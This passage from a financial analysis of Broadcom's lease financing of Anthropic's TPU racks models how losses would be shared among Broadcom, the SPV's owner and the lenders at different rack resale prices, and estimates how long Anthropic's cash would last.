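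The SPV couldn't accept notes in place of rent because it needs cash to pay its own lenders. Broadcom or its financing partner could pay the SPV on Anthropic's behalf and take a note from Anthropic for the same amount. But this may conflict with the agreement, under which "in no event shall any amount drawn on a Note be paid in cash". The clause might only prevent Anthropic from receiving cash, which could allow Broadcom to pay the SPV, but its plain wording is broader.

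In the October contracts, Broadcom and the lenders may have addressed whether Anthropic can borrow from Broadcom to pay its rent. The banks would have good reason to ask for this, since it would make a missed payment less likely. Broadcom would have equally good reason to refuse, because it would have to find the cash itself instead of waiting for the rent.

### An example with $10 billion of notes

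This example assumes that the contracts allow notes to fund the SPV's rent and that the SPV repays both layers of debt in proportion. It uses the earlier rent illustration, in which the SPV has borrowed the whole $63 billion at an average of 6.6% and Anthropic owes $15.2 billion in the first year. The results are calculations, not figures from the companies.

Suppose that Anthropic covers $10 billion of its first-year rent with notes:

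- Broadcom pays $10 billion in cash to the SPV, and Anthropic owes Broadcom $10 billion.
- The SPV uses about $2.7 billion of the money for interest and $7.3 billion to repay principal.
- About $5.0 billion of the principal goes to the first lien lenders, so the most Broadcom could owe under its residual value support falls by $5.0 billion.

The table compares Broadcom's position with what it would have been if Anthropic had paid the same rent from its own cash.

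| | Before the payment | After $10bn from Anthropic's cash | After $10bn funded by notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lien debt that Broadcom supports | $43.5bn | $38.5bn | $38.5bn |
| Notes that Anthropic owes Broadcom | $0 | $0 | $10.0bn |
| Total | $43.5bn | $38.5bn | $48.5bn |

Broadcom's direct claim on Anthropic rises by twice as much as its exposure under the guarantee falls, because only half of the $10 billion reduces the debt that Broadcom supports. The rest pays interest and repays the second lien debt. About $3.3 billion of Broadcom's money would go to the second lien lenders, whom it has not promised to protect.

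If the SPV repaid the banks first, all $7.3 billion of principal would reduce the first lien. Broadcom's total would then be $46.2 billion, still higher than before the payment.

The total gives equal weight to two different risks. Under the guarantee, the sale of the racks absorbs part of the loss before Broadcom pays anything. Repayment of a note doesn't depend on the racks, so Broadcom would have to recover its money from Anthropic's business and the restricted account, or from selling Anthropic's shares if it converted the note. A year later, the $10 billion of notes would also have grown to $10.9 billion, while each rent payment would have reduced the supported debt.

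The notes would delay Anthropic's payment and increase what it owes. Its lease liability would fall by about $7.3 billion and its debt to Broadcom would rise by $10 billion. The $2.7 billion difference is the interest it would otherwise have paid from its own cash.

Broadcom could still be better off than if it had lent nothing. Without the loan, Anthropic might have missed the payment, and Broadcom could have faced a claim on a guarantee of up to $43.5 billion while the market for used racks was weak. If Anthropic's cash shortage lasted only a few quarters, lending $10 billion at 9% would be a cheap way to avoid that. If Anthropic never recovered, Broadcom would probably still face a somewhat smaller claim and also lose much of the $10 billion. Broadcom may have no choice about lending, because it has committed to the facility and Anthropic can use it as long as Anthropic meets the conditions.

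If a financing partner supplied the $10 billion and Broadcom promised it nothing, Broadcom's exposure would fall to $38.5 billion, the same as if Anthropic had paid in cash. But such a partner would be hard to find just when Anthropic needed the notes.

The same shift can happen even if Anthropic can't use notes to pay the SPV's rent. Suppose Anthropic owes the SPV $10 billion and Broadcom another $10 billion for other equipment, but has only $10 billion in cash. It could pay the SPV in cash and Broadcom in notes. Broadcom would then be supporting the same $38.5 billion of debt and holding the same $10 billion of notes.

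How much Anthropic could borrow this way depends on how much rent it still owes directly to Broadcom. The October equipment accounts for an estimated $76 billion of the $125.2 billion lease commitment. If no other SPV takes over any of the rest, Anthropic would still owe Broadcom about $49 billion in rent, enough to use the whole $42 billion facility. If the June leases are also part of the commitment, only about $9 billion would remain, and Anthropic couldn't use most of the facility unless it also covered SPV rent or later leases.

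## Who loses how much if Anthropic stops paying

If Anthropic stopped paying rent, the SPV's owner and the second lien lenders would bear the first $19.5 billion of losses. Broadcom should cover the rest. The banks and bond investors in the first lien would lose money only if Broadcom's support were narrower than the announcement suggests or Broadcom couldn't pay. The total loss depends mainly on the resale price of the racks, about which there is very little public evidence.

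### From a missed payment to a sale

The October contracts aren't public, so this sequence relies on the announcement, the June terms and ordinary practice in equipment leasing.

Anthropic would probably have a short period to make up a missed payment. Meanwhile, the SPV would still owe its lenders about $1 billion of interest a quarter, assuming the 6.6% average rate from the earlier illustration. Without a cash reserve, the SPV would soon default too.

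If Anthropic didn't catch up on missed rent, the SPV could probably demand all the remaining rent at once, a risk Anthropic has warned investors about. The SPV would have a large claim on Anthropic's whole business, but cloud providers, data center owners and other landlords would have claims too, and collecting could take years.

A bankruptcy would delay creditors further, because US law generally bars them from seizing equipment from a bankrupt company without the court's permission. The company can also keep some leases and abandon others, but it has to make up missed payments on the ones it keeps. A court might also decide that a five-year lease covering the full cost of the racks is really a loan, in which case Anthropic could try to keep the racks and repay only what they were worth.

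Anthropic can't run Claude without chips, so it would want to keep the racks that earn more than they cost. The most likely result is lower rent on those racks. If the SPV accepted a 25% cut at the start of the lease, the rent would fall from $15.2 billion a year to $11.4 billion. The SPV could still pay the roughly $10.3 billion a year due on the first lien, and Broadcom might owe nothing. The lower layers would get the remaining $1.1 billion a year, but they are due almost $5 billion.

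If Anthropic gave up the racks, Broadcom could take over the lease and look for a new tenant, or have the racks sold, assuming it has the same rights as in June. The first lien lenders would be paid first from a sale, and Broadcom would cover any shortfall they had. The second lien lenders would receive only what was left, and the SPV's owner would be paid last.

### Losses at four sale prices

Suppose that Anthropic defaults after the SPV has raised the full $63 billion and spent it all on racks, but before the SPV has repaid anything. KSL reported that the first lien debt is $43.5 billion, and the other $19.5 billion includes any equity. The table assumes that Broadcom covers the whole first lien shortfall, and it leaves out selling costs, unpaid interest and anything the SPV later recovers from Anthropic.

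| Racks sell for | Sale brings in | First lien shortfall, paid by Broadcom | Loss for second lien and equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of cost | $50.4bn | $0 | $12.6bn |
| 60% of cost | $37.8bn | $5.7bn | $19.5bn |
| 40% of cost | $25.2bn | $18.3bn | $19.5bn |
| 20% of cost | $12.6bn | $30.9bn | $19.5bn |

Broadcom pays nothing as long as the racks sell for at least 69% of their cost. Below that, it pays $6.3 billion for every 10 percentage points the price falls. The lower layers have lost everything by then.

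At 80%, the second lien lenders lose $11.1 billion of their $18 billion, assuming the SPV's owner put in $1.5 billion that is lost first. Blackstone would bear half of the $11.1 billion if its $9 billion ranks equally with the rest of the second lien.

Actual losses could be somewhat larger. If only $60 billion of the financing pays for equipment, selling it at 40% of cost would bring in $24 billion, and Broadcom's payment would rise from $18.3 billion to $19.5 billion. If the sale took six months, interest on the first lien at 6% would add about $1.3 billion, which Broadcom or the lenders would have to bear.

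The June deal's 85% figure can be used to test what happens if Broadcom's promise is narrower. Suppose that Broadcom has to cover only 85% of the first lien debt, and the racks again sell for 40% of their cost:

- Broadcom's promise covers 85% of $43.5 billion, or $37.0 billion.
- The sale brings in $25.2 billion.
- Broadcom pays the difference, about $11.8 billion.
- The first lien lenders lose the remaining $6.5 billion.

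This is harsher than the June terms appear to be, because 85% of the whole June financing covered all of the senior notes. Broadcom announced that its October support would equal the first lien, so it would more likely pay the full $18.3 billion. But the lenders could lose billions of dollars if the unpublished formula provides less than that.

### How repayment changes the result

Every rent payment reduces the debt, so a later default should leave less for Broadcom to cover. The next table uses June interest rates and assumes the SPV repays each layer in five equal annual payments. Its last column gives the lowest sale price at which Broadcom would owe nothing, as a share of the racks' original cost.

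| Years of rent paid | First lien still owed | Lower layers still owed | Broadcom owes nothing at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $43.5bn | $19.5bn | 69% |
| 1 | $35.7bn | $16.2bn | 57% |
| 2 | $27.5bn | $12.6bn | 44% |
| 3 | $18.9bn | $8.8bn | 30% |
| 4 | $9.7bn | $4.6bn | 15% |

If Anthropic defaulted after two years and the racks sold for 40% of their original cost, Broadcom would pay $2.3 billion instead of $18.3 billion. The lower layers would lose $12.6 billion instead of $19.5 billion.

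But two-year-old racks should also sell for less than new ones. If the racks lose a fifth of their original cost each year, Broadcom never has to pay, and the lower layers lose at most about $2.4 billion after the first year. If their resale price halves every year, Broadcom would pay about $4 billion if Anthropic stopped paying after one year, $12 billion after two, $11 billion after three and $6 billion after four. Broadcom's maximum payment falls from the first rent payment onwards in both cases, but in the second its likely payment rises for about two years.

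If Anthropic failed before all the batches had arrived, Broadcom would still have the undelivered racks, or the parts for them, and would have to find another buyer. Any loss on them would be separate from the guarantee and isn't included in either table.

### What used TPU racks might be worth

TPU racks appear to have no published resale prices. Google has mostly kept TPUs in its own data centers and rented them out through its cloud service, so few other companies have had any to sell. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) have a more visible market, with live rental prices on sites such as Vast.ai.

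*Broadcom Becomes The House*, written after the June deal for the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, points out that custom chips suit a narrow range of work and have no deep resale market. It calls a guarantee of their value "closer to actuarial guesswork than underwriting", which seems fair because Broadcom has never had to sell a gigawatt of used TPUs.

**Ageing.** A newer chip usually does more work for the same electricity. If a data center can't get more power, its owner may replace racks that still work. In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused the largest cloud companies of overestimating how long their chips would stay useful. If Burry is right, the example in which chip prices halve every year may be more accurate than the one in which they fall each year by a fifth of the original cost.

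Electricity is cheap compared with the chips, though, so old racks should stay in use for some time. Running 1.5 gigawatts of equipment continuously would cost about $0.8 billion a year at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, while the illustrative rent on the October racks is $15.2 billion. A buyer who got the racks cheaply could charge customers far less than Anthropic was paying and still cover the power bill. The racks would be nearly worthless after a few years only if AI demand collapsed or the buyer had nowhere to run them.

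Google is the most obvious buyer of the racks, but it could offer a low price if no one else bid seriously. Roko's Basilisk reports that Blackstone committed $5 billion in May to a separate, Google-backed TPU venture, which may be able to take some of the racks. That might also help Blackstone recover part of its second lien loan. The venture would have to be much larger to take on the whole October deal.

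Programs for TPUs depend on Google's compiler, which translates a model's code into instructions for the chip. A buyer used to Nvidia's chips would need to adapt its programs, and would want Google to keep providing updates and repairs. Google would have good reason to help, since more users make TPUs more attractive, but it might be less helpful to a buyer that planned to undercut Google's cloud service. Whether the supply contracts require Google to support a later owner is not public.

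As with the June racks, a buyer who could use the racks at their current sites would probably pay the most, because the racks work in large connected groups and few companies have a spare gigawatt of power and cooling.

That buyer would also need a deal with whoever owns the building. The SPV owns the racks but, as far as is known, has no rights to the sites. Fluidstack has a ten-year lease at Lake Mariner, one of the June sites, with options for two five-year extensions, according to Epoch AI. The space should therefore remain available well after the racks' first lease ends. The equivalent terms for the October racks are undisclosed. A building owner who had just lost Anthropic as a tenant would presumably be eager to make a deal, unless another company wanted the power for newer chips.

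### Why Anthropic could fail when chips are cheap

The racks would be easiest to sell if Anthropic failed while demand for AI kept growing, for example because it lost customers to OpenAI or Google. Its competitors would then need more capacity. Morgan Stanley expected the largest cloud companies to spend $700 billion on capital investment in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Roko's Basilisk. Buying the October racks at 40% of their cost would take less than 3% of that 2027 spending.

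Even then, TPUs could fall in price more than other chips. Anthropic is probably the largest user of TPUs outside Google. Its failure would remove much of the demand for them and could put the June racks, another gigawatt or more, on the market at the same time.

A general slump in AI would be much worse. Anthropic's customers would spend less on Claude, other labs would cancel expansion plans, and potential buyers of used racks would struggle to borrow. Bankers call this wrong-way risk, meaning that the conditions that make a default more likely also increase the resulting loss. Lenders to airlines face some of it too, but there are hundreds of airlines and they don't all depend on one new technology.

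Broadcom would also lose sales. It expects AI semiconductor revenue to double to $230 billion in its 2028 financial year, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. That would be much harder without Anthropic. At the margin assumed earlier, losing one more order the size of the October deal would cost Broadcom about $19 billion of profit, slightly more than its guarantee payment if the racks sold for 40% of their cost. Cheap used racks would also compete with its new ones.

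If the June racks also sold for 40% of their cost before any repayment, Broadcom would owe about another $16 billion under the June guarantee. Rent payments should have reduced that amount by the time all the October racks are running.

Broadcom now also owns Anthropic shares. It was one of seven technology companies that together bought $26.0 billion of Class N stock alongside the IPO, as Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20. The announcement doesn't disclose how much Broadcom bought. Shareholders rank behind every creditor, so in a bankruptcy Broadcom could lose this whole investment, along with much of any money it had lent under the note facility.

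### How likely Anthropic is to run out of money

Anthropic's revenue rose to $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, from $1.382 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a $974 million profit in the second quarter, mainly because of $5.0 billion of expensive short-term computing and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. The donation charges used no cash, and without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

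The net loss of $23.3 billion is a poor measure of whether Anthropic can pay rent, because about $21.9 billion of it was the non-cash charge on convertible notes and similar instruments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

The spending commitments are the real concern. Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes gives the timing:

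- $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026.
- About $447.5 billion falls in periods through 2030, presumably including the $69.8 billion.
- Nearly all of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.
- About $213.8 billion of the total comes from agreements that Anthropic can end or that have conditions still to be met.
- Another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments is outside the total.

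Some of the contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic owes the money even if it doesn't use the capacity, while its customers have made no similar commitment. Kahn (2026) warned in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that this mismatch could put great pressure on margins if demand slowed. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of Anthropic's revenue came from services that customers pay for as they use them, so a drop in usage would reduce revenue almost immediately.

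Anthropic, however, has about $264 billion available, before fees and any spending since September. It had $146.6 billion of liquidity at the end of September, including an available credit line, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). It then received $91.6 billion from the IPO, after the underwriters bought additional shares, and $26.0 billion from the Class N sale.

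A rough calculation suggests how long this would last if revenue stopped growing. The "other costs" row is Anthropic's third-quarter expenses minus stock-based pay, the donation charges, and the $9.9 billion it spent on computing and infrastructure.

| Annual amounts | October 2026 to September 2027 | October 2027 to December 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue at the third-quarter pace | $68bn | $68bn |
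| Commitments due | $70bn | $116bn |
| Other costs | $18bn | $18bn |
| Cash used | $20bn | $66bn |

Anthropic would still have about $30 billion at the end of 2030. If revenue immediately fell by half and stayed there, Anthropic would run out of money in late 2029. By then, it would have paid around two years of rent on the first October racks, but later batches would have more debt left.

So Anthropic probably won't miss a payment soon after the racks arrive. But the calculation is crude, and some of what it leaves out could make a default happen sooner. Anthropic is likely to spend part of the cash on new commitments, and the $150 billion to $175 billion of payments outside the total would also use it up faster. A bank might refuse to lend under the credit line once Anthropic was in financial trouble. Companies also often seek protection from creditors while they still have cash to reorganise.

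Anthropic could also save money by ending some of the $213.8 billion of flexible agreements, and would probably do so before defaulting on a binding lease.

Continued growth would make the commitments much easier to meet. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, so at that pace it could double in less than a year. But growth had slowed from 144% in the second quarter, and price reductions and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the two quarters, Nolan reports. If competition keeps pushing prices down, Anthropic will need much more usage to earn the same revenue.

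### The dispute over suppliers financing their customers

Critics object that Broadcom is helping create demand for its own chips. If a supplier lends to its customers or guarantees their debts, investors can't easily tell how much those customers would have bought without help. In the telecom boom around 2000, equipment makers such as Lucent financed phone companies. When those companies later failed, the equipment makers lost both the loans and the customers.

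Broadcom's chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, said on the September earnings call that the company was helping two leading AI labs "bridge the gap between their current cash flow and the significant upfront investments" they need, according to SiliconANGLE. This is reasonable business if the labs' revenue catches up, but her statement also confirms that some of Broadcom's sales depend on financing.

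The criticism is weaker for Anthropic than for a customer that depends on its supplier for money. Anthropic's revenue comes from selling Claude, and about 78% of the $117.6 billion it raised in November came from the public offering rather than the seven technology companies. After the IPO, it had enough cash to buy all the October equipment outright, so Broadcom's support isn't hiding a complete inability to pay. Anthropic still benefits from the lease, because buying the equipment would have left it far less cash for its other commitments.

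The investors who put up $19.5 billion without a guarantee had a strong reason to examine Anthropic's finances closely. The first lien lenders had less reason to, so their willingness to lend is weaker evidence that Anthropic will pay.

Concentration is a more serious problem. Adding guarantees for a second AI lab would spread Broadcom's risk only if the two labs got into trouble at different times. A competitor's success could hurt one lab and help the other, but a general slump would hurt both. Today's strong demand, which defenders can point to, is also the reason both labs have taken on so many commitments.

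Roko's Basilisk goes further and argues that Broadcom can honour its promise only while AI demand stays strong, when nobody needs the promise. This seems too pessimistic. Broadcom generated $10.3 billion of free cash flow in one quarter, and at that pace it could cover the $18.3 billion payment in the 40% case in less than two quarters. Its cash flow would fall in a slump, but nearly a third of its revenue comes from software, which should hold up better than chip sales. Broadcom could probably also borrow. Paying $30.9 billion in the 20% case, on top of a large June claim, would be much harder, especially if Broadcom had given several more guarantees of this size.

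Epoch AI expects successful deals to build a record of payments that attracts more lenders and makes later financings cheaper. That is plausible over several years, but the record is only beginning, since the June racks started arriving in 2026 and the October racks haven't arrived yet. Lenders will also learn little about what happens in a slump or what used TPUs are worth from a few quarters of rent paid by a company with more than $200 billion in cash.

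In April 2026, before either deal, the International Monetary Fund noted that parts of the AI industry increasingly relied on circular financing but judged the effect on financial stability to be modest, according to Roko's Basilisk. The two deals have since added $98 billion of financing. Much of the risk is with private funds that disclose less than banks do, so regulators may struggle to work out which investors would bear the second lien's losses.
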